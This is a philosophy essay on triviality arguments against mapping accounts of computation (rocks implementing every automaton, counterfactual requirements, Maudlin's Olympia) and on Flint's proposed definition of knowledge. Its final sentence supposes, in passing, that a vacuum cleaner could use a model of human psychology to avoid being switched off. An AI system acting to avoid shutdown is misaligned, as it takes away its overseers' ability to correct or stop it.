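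According to Shagrir, Searle's and Putnam's arguments share two premises. The first is that every physical object can be mapped to every automaton in a way that preserves the automaton's transitions. The second is that such a mapping is enough for implementation. Together they imply that every object implements every automaton. Within the limits just described, Copeland and Putnam prove the first premise but not the second, which is the simple mapping account itself. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd can therefore treat the argument as a refutation of that account.

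### The threat to the computational theory of mind

Searle and Putnam wanted to show that something was wrong with the computational theory of mind, which explains minds by the computations that brains carry out. They were not trying to persuade anyone that walls run word processors. Putnam had helped to create the computational theory. In a 1967 paper proposing a version of it, he had already remarked that everything is, under some description, a "Probabilistic Automaton", an automaton whose transitions involve chance. Two decades later, he thought that observations of this kind undermined the theory.

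The arguments are most damaging to Chalmers's computational sufficiency thesis, which says that implementing the right kind of computation is enough to have a mind. If a rock implements every automaton, it implements the one that is enough for a mind, so it has a mind. Shagrir adds that a person's brain would implement infinitely many functional organizations besides the one the person thinks of as their own, so each person should have every possible mind at once. Bishop applies the argument to experience. If running a certain program is enough to produce feelings, the same feelings must occur in almost every open physical system, and he takes this as a reason to reject the claim that running a program is enough.

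Searle was attacking cognitivism, his name for the more modest view that the brain is a digital computer, whether or not that is enough to make it a mind. He asked whether someone could discover that brains compute, in the way that someone could discover that hearts pump blood. He argued that calling the brain a digital computer explains nothing if the stomach, the solar system and the state of Kansas are digital computers in the same sense.

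Schweizer argues that the pail of water refutes the computational theory of mind only if we accept the sufficiency thesis, that whatever implements the computations fundamental to the brain's thinking has a mind. Without this thesis, we can consistently say that those computations are fundamental to the brain's thinking and that the pail implements them too. Schweizer rejects the thesis and keeps the simple mapping account. He says no other science has a similar rule. Geologists, for example, don't have a tidy sufficient condition for being a tectonic plate. He thinks a theory of mind should start from abilities such as using language and planning, and a pail of water has no such abilities to explain.

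This avoids the conclusion that pails think, but it means we learn very little about a system from the claim that it implements a computation. As Shagrir observes, even someone who rejects the sufficiency thesis usually wants "the brain implements this computation" to describe something particular to the brain. On the simple mapping account, a chair implements the same computation.

The triviality arguments threaten computer science as well as theories of the mind. Computer scientists work hard to find faster ways to factor large numbers into primes, and then build machines that use them. But if the arguments are right, Shagrir points out, a rock is already running the slow method and the fast one at the same time. The arguments would then remove the difference between a computer and a rock, and between one program and another. The weaker view that everything computes *something* would still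 allow a laptop and a rock to compute different things.

Schweizer's response is unusual because, according to Shagrir, most critics accept that suitable mappings are easy to find but deny that a mapping is enough for implementation.

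## Do counterfactual and causal requirements block the argument?

One objection to treating Putnam's mapping as sufficient for implementation is that it covers only what the rock did between 12:00 and 12:07. A computer running WordStar puts an "a" on the screen when someone presses A, and would have put a "b" there if they had pressed B. The *counterfactual requirement* is that a mapping must also hold for states and inputs that did not occur.

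Chalmers states the requirement in terms of *strong conditionals*. "Whenever the rock was in A, it went into B" is true if that is what happened during the seven minutes. The strong conditional requires that the rock would go into B if it were in A, however it came to be in A. Chalmers compares this with gravity, which would not be a law if bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today because of unusual conditions.

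Putnam's rock fails the strong version even for the changes it actually went through. Its sequence of states depended on the heat and radiation that reached it. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock could have gone from A to configurations that belong to neither A nor B. The rock also fails for states that never occurred. Suppose the automaton also has a rule that C leads to D. Putnam's mapping assigns nothing to C or D. We could label some unused configurations C and others D, but we would have no reason to expect the ones labeled C to lead to the ones labeled D.

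Putnam had briefly answered a different counterfactual objection, which requires that the rock would not have entered B if it had not been in A. The philosopher David Lewis judged such claims by what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours. Putnam thought this similarity was vaguer than the notion it was supposed to explain. Chalmers avoids this problem because a strong conditional covers all, or perhaps most, situations in which the system is in A, whether or not they resemble the actual one.

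### Copeland's honest models

Copeland proved that a labeling scheme exists for any object with enough parts, but in 1996 he also proposed a way to block the conclusion. He requires a model to be *honest*, meaning that its labels may not be chosen after the event and must make the right counterfactual claims about the machine true.

The rule about timing excludes the way we chose molecules for the copying program in Copeland's proof, which was to look, after the step, for two that were moving right. If we had to name the molecules for the two registers beforehand, and each was equally likely to be moving left or right, we would get both registers correct one time in four. We would succeed for ten steps in a row about once in a million attempts.

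Bishop (2004), in *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds*, answers a similar objection about timing, that we can match a robot's states to those of a cup of tea only after learning the robot's inputs. He imagines running the robot twice from the same starting state with the same inputs. Before the second run, we know the inputs and can predict all the robot's states. Bishop argues that this knowledge can't change what the robot experiences.

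This helps with the robot but not with the tea, because we also need to know the tea's future configurations. Bishop has an all-knowing predictor work these out from the conditions at the boundary of the cup. Chalmers said Putnam's omniscient being was not entitled to that information. But Bishop also replaces the tea with a simple counter, whose sequence we know in advance, so we can fix all the labels before it starts.

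### A clock and a dial

Chalmers himself shows that strong conditionals do not exclude objects like the counter. He defines a *clock* as a part of a system that reliably passes through a sequence of states, whatever happens around it. A *dial* is a part that has many possible states and stays in whichever one it is put in. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial. According to Chalmers, every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. This result excludes few objects, because putting a wristwatch inside a system would add both parts, as Sprevak notes in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (2012).

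We can treat a fuse as a two-state automaton in which "intact" changes to "blown" at the next step and "blown" stays "blown". Suppose we want a rock with a clock and a dial to implement this automaton, starting from "blown". With the dial at 1, we label the rock "blown" at every clock state. The run never reaches "intact", so we use the dial's second position to represent that state.

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 or later |
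| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dial at 1 | blown | blown | blown | blown |
| Dial at 2 | intact | blown | blown | blown |

The rock always moves one column to the right and stays in its row. From any cell, the next label is the one the fuse's rule requires. This is true of the second row even if the dial never leaves position 1, because the rock would have gone through "intact, blown, blown" if someone had set the dial to 2 at the start. If the dial has other positions, we can label them all "blown". The strong conditionals then hold for every state, although the rock contains nothing that resembles a fuse.

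The same method works for any automaton without inputs. We run the automaton from one state and write the states it visits in the first row. If any states are missing, we run it from one of them to fill another row, and repeat until every state appears. Putnam's alternating machine needs only one row, since a single run visits both A and B.

The clock must never return to an earlier state. If it went from 4 back to 1, the second row would lead from "blown" to "intact". Chalmers therefore assumes a clock with infinitely many states, and thinks most continuous systems probably contain one. With such a clock, the mapping also meets Copeland's two conditions, because we can write out the table before the run and its counterfactual claims are true.

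Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are unsuitable for describing minds. Such an automaton follows a single path that ends in a loop, or at best one of several. A wind-up toy or a videotape of someone's life can also go through a fixed sequence, but a person would have behaved differently if events had gone differently.

### Keeping a record of the inputs

A clock and a dial can't implement most automata with inputs. Consider an automaton that tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. When it is in the state "even", an input of 0 should keep it there and an input of 1 should move it to "odd". But if we label a clock's state 3 "even", the clock goes to 4 whatever the input, and we can't label 4 both "even" and "odd".

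Chalmers shows that this problem disappears if the system also has an *input memory*, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. One example is a paper tape that records each input. After the inputs 1, 0 and 1, the tape reads 101, and we label it "even". If the next input is 0, the tape will read 1010, which we also label "even", and if it is 1, the tape will read 1011, which we label "odd". If we label every possible tape this way, every state and input will lead to the right next state, although nothing in the system counts 1s or tells odd from even.

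We label each tape with the state that the automaton would reach after the inputs recorded on it. The dial provides starting points for states that the automaton can't reach from its first state. A system with a dial and an input memory therefore implements every automaton that has the same pattern of inputs and outputs as the system, including the outputs the system would give to inputs it never receives.

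In Chalmers's example, one machine outputs 0 whatever it receives. Another calculates whether the number it receives is prime, then outputs 0 either way. If we attach a dial and an input memory to the first machine, it implements the second. Chalmers calls this counterintuitive but says "we are stuck with it". The result also gives Putnam much of what he wanted. If minds depended on automata of this kind, any two people with the same dispositions to behave would have the same mind, as long as each carried a video camera and a dial.

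We might try to exclude the tape because it has no effect on what the machine does. Chalmers leaves this possibility open but sees a difficulty. The second machine outputs 0 whether or not the number is prime, so its calculation has no effect on its output either. A rule that excluded the tape for this reason would exclude the calculation too.

### Automata with separate parts

Chalmers's own solution is to describe computations by their parts. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, a state is a list of components, and a rule determines each component's next value from the previous list and the inputs. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system and the strong conditionals hold for every combination of component values.

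For example, suppose two memory cells swap their contents at every step, so that [0, 1] becomes [1, 0]. If we treat each list as a single state, a clock and a dial implement the resulting four-state automaton. But if the cells must be separate regions, the left region has to respond to the right one. When the left cell holds 0, it must stay at 0 if the right cell holds 0 and change to 1 if the right cell holds 1. If the left region contains only its own clock and dial, it will do the same thing in both cases.

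Giving each region a record of the external inputs doesn't help, because the left region still has no information about the right one. For the trick to work, each region must record the complete state of every region, including their records. In an automaton with three components in states a, b and c, each region must next contain abc, along with any input. Each region's record therefore triples in length at every step. After 100 steps it is 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, times as long.

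Chalmers points out that such a system would soon be larger than the known universe. A brain has far more than three components, so a fake version would reach that size within a fraction of a second of the brain's life. He concludes that any physically possible system that implements a complex combinatorial-state automaton does so because its parts interact in the right way.

He doesn't think this settles the matter completely, because the gigantic system is still logically possible and still satisfies his definition. To exclude it, he suggests requiring that a uniform causal mechanism underlie each transition, or that the states be causally relevant, but he leaves the details open.

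### Does the requirement of separate parts work?

In a 2012 exchange about this account in the *Journal of Cognitive Science*, Sprevak argues that Chalmers has mostly changed the notation. We can turn any list of numbers into a single number by using the entries as exponents of successive primes. The list [3, 1] becomes 2³ × 3¹ = 24, and [1, 3] becomes 2¹ × 3³ = 54. Replacing each list with its number gives an ordinary automaton with exactly the same transitions, and ordinary automata are easy to implement.

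Chalmers anticipated this, which is why he requires separate regions. Without that condition, he says, any system that implements the single-number version would also implement the list version. The whole defense therefore depends on what counts as a separate region.

Sprevak argues that the condition excludes some real computers. A machine could store different components as different frequencies of vibration in the same place, much as AM radio stations share the air. Early computers stored data as pulses that all passed through the same regions of mercury-filled tubes. Modern computers move data around in memory and keep track of it with pointers. Chalmers had already mentioned pointers and proposed handling them in two stages. The computer would implement a more complicated automaton whose parts stay in place, and a purely mathematical relation would connect that automaton to the one we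 care about.

Sprevak also argues that requiring separate regions is not enough to exclude trivial implementations. He divides an object into neighboring regions, each of which is an open system and so, by Putnam's argument, implements any automaton. He treats the boundaries between the regions as their inputs and outputs, so that each region counts as receiving information from its neighbors. The regions can then go through the lists of states that the combinatorial-state automaton requires. Sprevak says it is not hard to extend this to strong conditionals.

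This last step looks doubtful. To imitate the swapping cells, the left region must end up in one group of states if the right region counts as 0, and in another if it counts as 1. It could do this by recording everything about the right region, but the right region would also have to record everything about the left, and the records would grow as Chalmers describes. The records could stay short if the right region sent a signal that depended only on whether it counted as 0 or 1, but then the two regions would contain something very much like working memory cells. Sprevak's construction shows that one run of such an automaton is easy to find in separate regions, but it doesn't meet Chalmers's requirement that we be able to vary the parts independently and still get the right result.

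Curtis Brown and Matthias Scheutz also criticized Chalmers's account in the exchange. Brown objected that combinatorial-state automata are too powerful because they can perform any computation in a single step. Each component's next value can depend in any way on the previous values of all the components, so a rule could replace a large number with its prime factors without specifying a method for finding them. Chalmers's 1996 paper contains a partial answer. Turing machines and similar devices change each part according to a few neighboring parts, and we can require the physical system to have the same local connections.

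Sprevak finds that Chalmers's translation still loses some distinctions. A Turing machine has a head, which controls the computation, and a tape, which contains the data. The translation puts both into one long list that doesn't show which entries belong to the head. Sprevak thinks a system should count as a Turing machine only if its head and tape are physically different kinds of thing.

Despite these criticisms, Sprevak thinks Chalmers was right to require independent parts, but he thinks we still lack a good account of what makes parts independent. In *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, Mallah proposes tests based on information instead of location. Such a test could in principle count two frequencies on the same wire as independent parts if each carries its own value.

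### Can unused possibilities affect experience?

These disputes are about whether counterfactual requirements exclude enough. Bishop and the philosopher Tim Maudlin argue that these requirements make conscious experience depend on things that can't affect it.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, imagines a robot, R1, that looks at a red square and reports its color. He supposes that R1's program gives it an experience of bright red. The square never changes, so the program never uses its branches for blue or green. Deleting the unused branches one at a time eventually produces a robot, R2, that can only go through one fixed sequence of states. If counterfactuals matter to experience, the red must fade or vanish somewhere between R1 and R2. But each deletion removes only a branch that the robot was not using, so Bishop concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience. Since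 a rock can go through R2's sequence under Putnam's mapping, he thinks the counterfactual requirement does not block his argument about conscious rocks.

Chalmers objected that R1 responds to its input while R2 behaves like a clockwork toy. Bishop replies with a case where R1's camera breaks and the stored image stays red whatever is in front of the camera. R1 is now as insensitive to the world as R2, but its program still runs on the same data, so its experience should be the same.

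This reply seems weaker than the argument it defends. The broken camera cuts R1 off from the world, but R1's program would still respond if someone changed the stored image, whereas R2's would not. Chalmers similarly says that people who are blind, deaf and paralyzed still implement an automaton with inputs, because their inner states would change if something stimulated the visual cortex. Bishop's example shows that experience doesn't require a working connection to the world, but it doesn't show that experience would remain if the program were no longer sensitive to its own data.

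*Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin 1989) gives an argument that does not need a series of deletions. A machine called Klara runs a program that is supposed to produce an experience such as a toothache. Its tape is a row of water troughs, full for 1 and empty for 0. For one run, we can find out in advance which troughs Klara will visit and what it will do to each. We then arrange the troughs in the order of those visits, using pipes to connect duplicates of any trough visited more than once. A simple arm can now move along the row, filling and emptying the right troughs without checking what is in them.

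The arm isn't computing anything interesting, because it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. Maudlin therefore adds a float to each trough and chains each float to a copy of Klara. A block of wood holds each copy motionless at the corresponding step of the program. If a trough's contents differ from those in the original run, its float moves and pulls the block away. That copy of Klara then takes over and the arm stops. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. It satisfies all the program's counterfactuals, but during the original run no float moves and every copy of Klara stays still.

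Now we slip a thin piece of metal between the motionless gears of each copy, without touching them. If a float pulled the wooden block away, the gears would jam against the metal. The counterfactuals are now false, so Olympia is no longer running the program. But the original run goes exactly as before. Maudlin also imagines the chains slowly rusting. On the computational theory, Olympia's toothache ends as soon as the chains are too weak to pull a block, even though nothing ever pulls on them.

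Maudlin concludes that three claims can't all be true: running the right program is enough for an experience, only a system performing a nontrivial computation can have one, and what a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period. The first two belong to the computational theory. Someone could try to save all three by saying that a change in counterfactuals is a change in activity. Maudlin answers that if we remove pins from a pinball machine that the ball never comes near, the ball takes the same path for the same reasons, although a different shot would now end up elsewhere.

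Computationalists can reject the third claim, but doing so has a counterintuitive consequence. Suppose that two recordings of a brain show every neuron firing in exactly the same way, and that between the recordings someone cut a connection that the brain did not use during either one. Most people would say that the person had the same experience both times, but computationalists who reject the claim would have to allow that the person might have been conscious only the first time.

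*The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) defends the computational theory by adding the condition that a system computes only if its input actively causes what it does. Olympia's troughs don't cause the arm's movements, so she is not computing during the original run, with or without the metal. The theory therefore does not imply that the metal could end a toothache. The condition also excludes a clock that would go through the same states whatever its input. But it implies that true counterfactuals are not enough for computation, since Olympia satisfies them all.

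The philosopher Colin Klein gives a different answer, based on dispositions. An object can have a disposition even when the corresponding counterfactual is false. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it would not break if someone dropped it. Klein holds that computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it, so extra structure is not necessary. On his view, a system can run a program on some inputs even if it couldn't run it on others.

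On this view, deleting the branch for blue squares reduces the range of inputs that Bishop's robot can handle but does not change what it is doing with the red square, so its experience no longer depends on unused branches. But this view gives up Chalmers's requirement that a system have every transition in the automaton's table. It isn't obvious what would then exclude a clock, since a clock also goes through its states because of what it is made of.

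### Does the objection apply to knowledge?

Bishop and Maudlin chose experience because it happens at a particular time, but most people think of knowledge as a disposition. Someone who is asleep still knows the capital of France, because they would give the right answer if we woke them and asked. So we would expect knowledge to depend on what a system would do in other situations, even if those situations never occur.

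Bishop comes close to accepting this. In his 2004 paper, he discusses the computer scientist Peter Fletcher's objection that one right answer does not show that a machine recognizes a string of symbols in some language, because we also need to know what it would have done with other strings. Bishop allows that recognition may require the machine's full set of transitions, and denies only that experience does. The same point applies to knowledge in his example of a clockwork robot, R2. It says "red" in front of a red square but would also say "red" in front of a blue one, so we would not say that it knows the square's color. Its report also has no mutual information with the color, since the report is the same in every case.

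Maudlin admits that Olympia may not threaten a computational theory of dispositional properties such as intelligence and understanding, but he thinks the theory still has trouble with the particular acts in which we exercise them. Suppose Olympia solves a problem while the metal pieces are out of the way, and then solves it again after we have moved them between the gears. On the computational theory, she solved it intelligently the first time and stupidly the second, although she did exactly the same things. Similarly, if Olympia prints "Paris" on both occasions, it seems odd that a few pieces of metal should determine whether she answered from knowledge.

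But we already make judgments like this about people. If a student answers "56" when asked for 7 × 8, we find out whether the student knows it by asking for 6 × 9 and 7 × 7. A student who says "56" to everything doesn't know the answer, even though that answer was right. Maudlin could reply that we judge this student differently from one who knows the answer because they arrive at "56" by different processes. In Olympia's case the process is the same both times, so only the counterfactuals could justify a different judgment.

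Bishop's gradual deletions also seem less troubling for knowledge than for experience. It is hard to believe that removing an unused branch could make a vivid experience of red disappear, but it is not strange that a robot knows less and less about color as it loses its ability to identify colors one at a time. There may be no exact point at which it stops knowing that the square is red, just as there is often no exact point at which a person forgets something.

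The objection therefore gives some reason to doubt that a system used its knowledge on a given occasion, but little reason to doubt that it has the knowledge. Flint's definition is about having knowledge, since he wanted to count the ship's map even though nobody used it before the ship sank. A counterfactual requirement is reasonable for his purposes, but it makes knowledge harder to locate. During the original run, Olympia's arm and troughs go through the same changes whether or not the copies of Klara can take over. Examining only those parts during that run would not show whether Olympia would get the right answer from a different tape.

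## Does the digital abstraction definition survive these arguments?

Flint's equation, g(T(x)) = F(g(x)), must hold for every configuration x. Putnam's labels cover only seven minutes of a rock's history, so they don't satisfy it as they stand.

We can't put the remaining configurations in just any group and still satisfy the equation. If they all go into a third group, C, the rock goes from A to C at 12:07, although it went from A to B at 12:01, so the present group no longer predicts the next one. If they all go into B instead, the rock is still in B at 12:08, when it should have returned to A.

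A more careful labeling does satisfy the equation everywhere, provided the system is closed and deterministic and never repeats a configuration. We keep alternating A and B before 12:00 and after 12:07, and do the same for every other history the system could have had. If two histories lead to the same configuration, we choose their labels so that they agree from then on. Flint doesn't discuss this construction, but his container is a closed system, so anything that might disturb the rock is already part of the configuration.

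The definition therefore excludes Putnam's own mapping but not a modest extension of it. Admitting the extension matters less here than it would for a theory of mind, because Flint also requires the layer to have mutual information with the world. It is harder to determine whether easily found layers can meet that requirement too.

### Choosing among layers

In a closed deterministic system, the equation always holds if all configurations go in one group or if each gets its own group. These two groupings set the lowest and highest scores the definition can give, and Flint mentions neither. The single group has 0 bits of information about anything. With separate groups, F is the law of physics T, and the layer has the same amount of information about the world as the physical state, which is the plain mutual information that Flint had already rejected.

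According to Flint's summary of the definition in his opening essay, knowledge accumulates whenever a digital abstraction layer exists and the relevant mutual information increases. If any layer counts, the finest one always qualifies, so the definition still implies that the rock knows about human affairs.

Requiring a layer to group at least some configurations together hardly helps. In the memory cell with ten charge levels, levels 1 and 2 both lead to level 2, so we can group 1 and 2 and leave the other eight levels separate. This grouping satisfies the equation and still distinguishes 2 from 3, so it has a full bit of information about the lamp whose stray light raises the charge from 2 to 3. The low/high grouping has none, yet both are digital abstraction layers of the same cell at the same moment.

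A tester still has to choose among levels that seem natural. In the letter-recalling network that Rosas trained, one closed level tracks only which letter the network is recalling, while another also tracks whether the letter is mirrored. The rotations and reflections of a square contain eight smaller families of symmetries, apart from the trivial one, and each produces a different closed level. Whether the network knows that a letter is mirrored therefore depends on which level the tester uses, even though each level is enough to predict its own future.

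### A mark that lasts

A simpler case is harder to dismiss than the finest grouping, which nobody would call an abstraction. Suppose the lamp stands beside a rock, and the heat cracks the rock if the lamp is on. Someone then takes the lamp away. We put all configurations with a crack in group 1 and all those without one in group 0. The rock stays cracked or whole, so F leaves each group as it is. If the lamp was equally likely to be on or off, the layer has one bit of information about it, and the definition implies that the rock knows whether the lamp was on.

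This example uses the same rule as two of Flint's, though it isn't his. A base in the genome stays the same from one moment to the next, and so does a bit in a memory cell that nobody is writing to. If the definition excluded the crack for staying the same, it would also exclude the base and the bit.

Flint wanted the definition to exclude information that is difficult to retrieve, but the equation tests only whether a grouping predicts itself. If the thousand faint marks from earlier last, we can group the rock's configurations by what the majority of the marks indicate. The majority never changes, so this grouping is a layer, and it has nearly a full bit of information about the lamp. The definition excludes the marks only if they fade, even if they are far too small for anyone to read.

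Someone could accept that the cracked rock has a little knowledge, just as we might say that tree rings contain a record of droughts, but Flint would probably resist this. In the comments under his opening essay, he imagines recording the moon's path over many nights by carving marks into a piece of wood. The carving is a simple representation, but he denies that it contains actionable knowledge in the way that a textbook on Newtonian mechanics does. Both the carving and the textbook's print are lasting marks, so the "stay the same" rule holds for both and gives no reason to treat them differently.

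### A rock with a clock and a bit

A rock with one lasting mark can also appear to run a program. Let e be 1 if the rock has the mark and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the rock also contains a clock t that cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3. At each step, the clock advances and the mark stays as it is. We now group the rock's configurations by

g(e, t) = e XOR (t mod 2).

Here t mod 2 is 0 when t is even and 1 when t is odd. XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same.

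| | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mark (e = 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mark (e = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each step takes the rock one column to the right, or from the last column back to the first. The group flips every time, so if F swaps 0 and 1, the equation holds for all eight configurations. A clock with three positions wouldn't work, because going from t = 2 back to t = 0 would leave the group unchanged.

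Under this grouping, the rock starts with the bit e and repeatedly applies NOT to it. Anyone who knows t can recover e by calculating g XOR (t mod 2). If the lamp made the mark, the group and the time together give the full bit about the lamp.

The group's mutual information with the lamp is one bit if a tester looks at the rock at the same clock time in every run. It is zero if the tester looks at random moments, because the group is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not the lamp was on. If the container also holds a second clock that keeps the same time as the rock's, the group at random moments still has no information about the lamp alone or the second clock alone, but it has one bit about the two together. Flint's definition would count this bit because it compares the layer with everything in the container.

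The flipping program isn't special. Give the rock a row of marks b and a clock that starts at 0 and never repeats, and let P be one step of any program that can take b as its starting state. We group by the state that the program would reach after t steps:

g(b, t) = Pᵗ(b).

One step later, the clock reads t + 1 and the group is Pᵗ⁺¹(b), which is P applied to the previous group. The equation holds for every row of marks at every time. If the marks represent two numbers and P is a step in a procedure for multiplying them, the rock will eventually be in the group for their product. This is Chalmers's clock and dial construction again, except that the dial's setting comes from the world.

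*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) observes that people have presumed that causal and counterfactual requirements would get around the triviality arguments. The rock in this example meets the counterfactual requirement exactly. Dehghani holds that computation differs from arbitrary relabeling because the dynamics preserve the correspondence, and Flint's equation expresses the same condition. But the dynamics also preserve this relabeling, which is about as arbitrary as a relabeling can be. Dehghani's further conditions on noise wouldn't exclude it either if the mark were a deep crack and the clock were reliable.

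With a clock, we can even recover marks that fade. Suppose a sealed container obeys laws that can be run backward, so each configuration has only one possible predecessor. We can then group configurations by whether the rock had the mark when the clock read zero. To find a configuration's group, we read the clock and run the laws back by that many steps. One step later, we run them back one step more and reach the same starting point, so the group never changes. Some layer will therefore include any record, however scattered it becomes within the container. If the mark's information has spread into the air as heat, though, the layer belongs to the whole container and not to the rock.

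Ordinary computers have a related problem. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, show that many fixed physical systems perform infinitely many different computations, depending on how someone decodes their states. They distinguish computers that people built, whose designers chose a decoding in advance, from brains, cells and insect colonies, for which nobody chose one. If we found an alien computer with its instruction manual, we would know the correct decoding even though no human built it. Flint's tester has no manual, so even if the container holds a computer that someone built, the tester has to pick one decoding out of many by examining the physics alone.

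### A grouping can't add information

There is one thing that no grouping can do. Let W be some fact about the world, such as whether the lamp was on, and let X be the rock's physical state. The group g(X) depends only on X, so

I(W; X) = I(W; g(X)) + I(W; X | g(X)).

The last term is the information about W that someone who already knew the group would gain by learning the exact physical state. It can't be negative, so the group never has more information about the world than the physical state has.

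If the lamp had no effect on the rock, every grouping of the rock's configurations has zero bits of information about the lamp. If the rock has a single mark that is wrong about the lamp one time in ten, and nothing else in the rock depends on the lamp, no grouping can have more than 0.53 bits. The limit also holds in the clock example. Knowing the time raises the information from zero bits to one, but the physical state includes the clock, so it had the full bit all along.

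The limit assumes we fix one grouping before the runs begin. If a tester looked at the lamp and then chose which configurations to call 1, the labels would match the lamp perfectly, but the information would come from the tester. Copeland's rule against choosing labels after the event excludes this.

Flint's definition is therefore less vulnerable to triviality arguments than the simple mapping account. We can find a layer in which a rock runs a word processor, but not one in which it knows the outcome of a coin toss that never affected it. The definition still fails seriously, because it too readily counts the information a rock does have as knowledge, and a rock in daylight has information about a great many things.

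### The objections of 2021

Flint originally thought that layers would explain why a computer that draws a diagram of its own processor gains self-knowledge and a rock doesn't. He proposed that self-knowledge is an increase in the mutual information between a system's high-level and low-level configurations.

A reader of *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* pointed out that the low-level configuration determines the high-level one. If we already know the exact physical state, learning the group adds no uncertainty, so H(g(X), X) is just H(X), and

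I(g(X); X) = H(g(X)) + H(X) − H(X) = H(g(X)).

The supposed self-knowledge is only the entropy of the layer. Flint agreed that he had overlooked this and that layers don't solve the problem.

The definition would wrongly attribute the most self-knowledge to a memory full of random bits, because such a memory has the highest possible entropy. A computer with the same processor in every run draws the same diagram of it every time, so the diagram has no entropy and would not count as self-knowledge.

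The same calculation affects knowledge of the outside world, because Flint compares the layer with the whole system, including the region that contains the layer. Taken literally, the definition implies that the broken sensor, which reads 0 or 1 at random, has one bit of knowledge. We can easily correct this by comparing the layer only with what lies outside the region, as in the lamp examples. For self-knowledge, we could compare one part of the computer with another. For example, if the processor had one of 16 equally likely designs, a correct diagram in memory would contain four bits of information about the design.

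Flint raised the other main objection himself. A computer that merely records every image from its camera has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as one that uses the same images to build a model. Like a grouping, a program that turns recordings into a model can't add information about the world.

Suppose a lamp comes on at the same hour every day, and each of the 24 hours is equally likely. One machine keeps 30 days of hourly readings from a slightly unreliable sensor, which take up 720 bits. Another works out the hour from those readings, stores it and deletes them. The stored hour contains at most 4.6 bits of information about the world. The readings contain at least as much information about the hour, and they may also reveal when someone walked past the sensor. So under the definition, the machine that understood the pattern can't know more than the machine that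 only kept the readings, and usually knows less.

If the second machine keeps the readings as well as the answer, its score is the same as before it computed the answer. This is awkward for Flint, who wanted to detect a robot vacuum cleaner that had begun to model human psychology. If the vacuum derived its model from stored video without deleting anything, a tester measuring mutual information throughout would see no change.

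The difficulty is clearest in mathematics. The reader duck_master, who defended mutual information, said they had no idea what 384,384 × 20,201 was before using a calculator, which gave 7,764,941,184. The product is the same in every run, so it has zero entropy and nothing can have mutual information with it. Using the calculator seems to produce knowledge, but it can't count as knowledge under the definition. In a later comment, duck_master described a computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of what it observes. A hash is a scrambled summary that is extremely hard to reverse. The computer may have a lot of mutual information with its surroundings, but presumably nobody could act on it.

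### Repairs and their costs

The rock with a clock flips its group regardless of what happens around it, so we could exclude it by requiring a layer to respond to inputs. The cracked rock would also fail once the lamp was gone, unless some new event could still change its group. But this requirement would also exclude a finished map, which doesn't respond to the coastline, and a computer without working sensors, which may still be drawing conclusions from what it has stored. We could instead require the layer to have responded when the information arrived. The finished map would then pass, but so would the cracked rock, because its crack formed when the lamp was on and because of it.

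This condition also fails to rule out recordings, because a data recorder responds to every input it receives. The recorder is in effect the input memory that Chalmers used to make one machine implement another, and its tapes can be grouped so that the groups respond to inputs in whatever way the chosen program requires.

Another repair is to require non-trivial transitions, so that a layer in which every group just stays the same doesn't count. Dehghani applies this requirement to computation, writing that "Physical memory is not yet computation." For a definition of knowledge this is a serious problem, because the requirement also excludes the genome and the ship's paper map. A memory cell would count only as part of a computer whose bits change in non-trivial ways. But then a crack in the computer's case could count too, since the bits and the crack together form a layer with the same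 non-trivial changes. The clock example also shows that a mark that stays the same can easily be turned into a group that changes.

Rosas and colleagues set trivial levels aside more carefully, by asking how many states the simplest machine that predicts a level would need. A level of only fresh random noise needs one state, so they class it as trivial, along with the grouping that puts everything together. In a row of cells under rule 60, the number of live cells is always even after the first step, so its parity is also trivial. They count the parity under rule 150 as non-trivial because it can be odd or even, so it stores one bit. The crack in the rock is also non-trivial by this standard, so their test excludes noise but not lasting marks.

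A third approach is to require that something use the information. Flint tries this in his next essay, *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, with a computer-driven go-kart that watches the track ahead and plans its turns. Suppose we freeze the world just as the go-kart enters a right turn and replace the turn with a left one. The go-kart takes the left turn worse than if it had approached it normally, because it has already committed to going right. Flint proposes to measure knowledge by this loss of performance, averaged over many such swaps.

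The test handles the data recorder well. This is a go-kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall, corrects its course a little and continues, while saving all its sensor data to a hard drive. Swapping the turns doesn't change how it drives, so it has no knowledge of the track. But the ship that sinks with its map unused fails the test for the same reason, and Flint rejected the definition because of this case. A reader replied that the two cases should be judged the same way, since we could open the go-kart and find accurate recordings just as we could board the ship and find an accurate map.

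A measure of performance also needs a goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use the system's own survival as the goal rather than choosing one from outside. They define *semantic information* as the information about its surroundings that a system needs to keep existing. To measure it, they scramble the connection between the system and its surroundings and see whether this makes the system less able to survive.

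If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to crumble within a year, so the information in them is worth almost nothing. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean are much the same an hour later. But birds that remember where they hid food are more likely to die if we move them to a random forest. The amount of semantic information is the least information we can leave in place without reducing the system's chances of survival. This excludes the stray marks, the crack and any recording that the system never uses, however much mutual information they have.

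The method requires choosing where the system ends and its environment begins, how long to wait, which range of starting conditions to consider and how to measure continued existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use low entropy as the measure, and suggest making the other choices to maximize the measured semantic information. But survival is a poor substitute for the knowledge that Flint was looking for. A detailed model of human psychology would add nothing to a vacuum cleaner's measured semantic information unless it helped the vacuum to keep running, for example by helping it to avoid being switched off.

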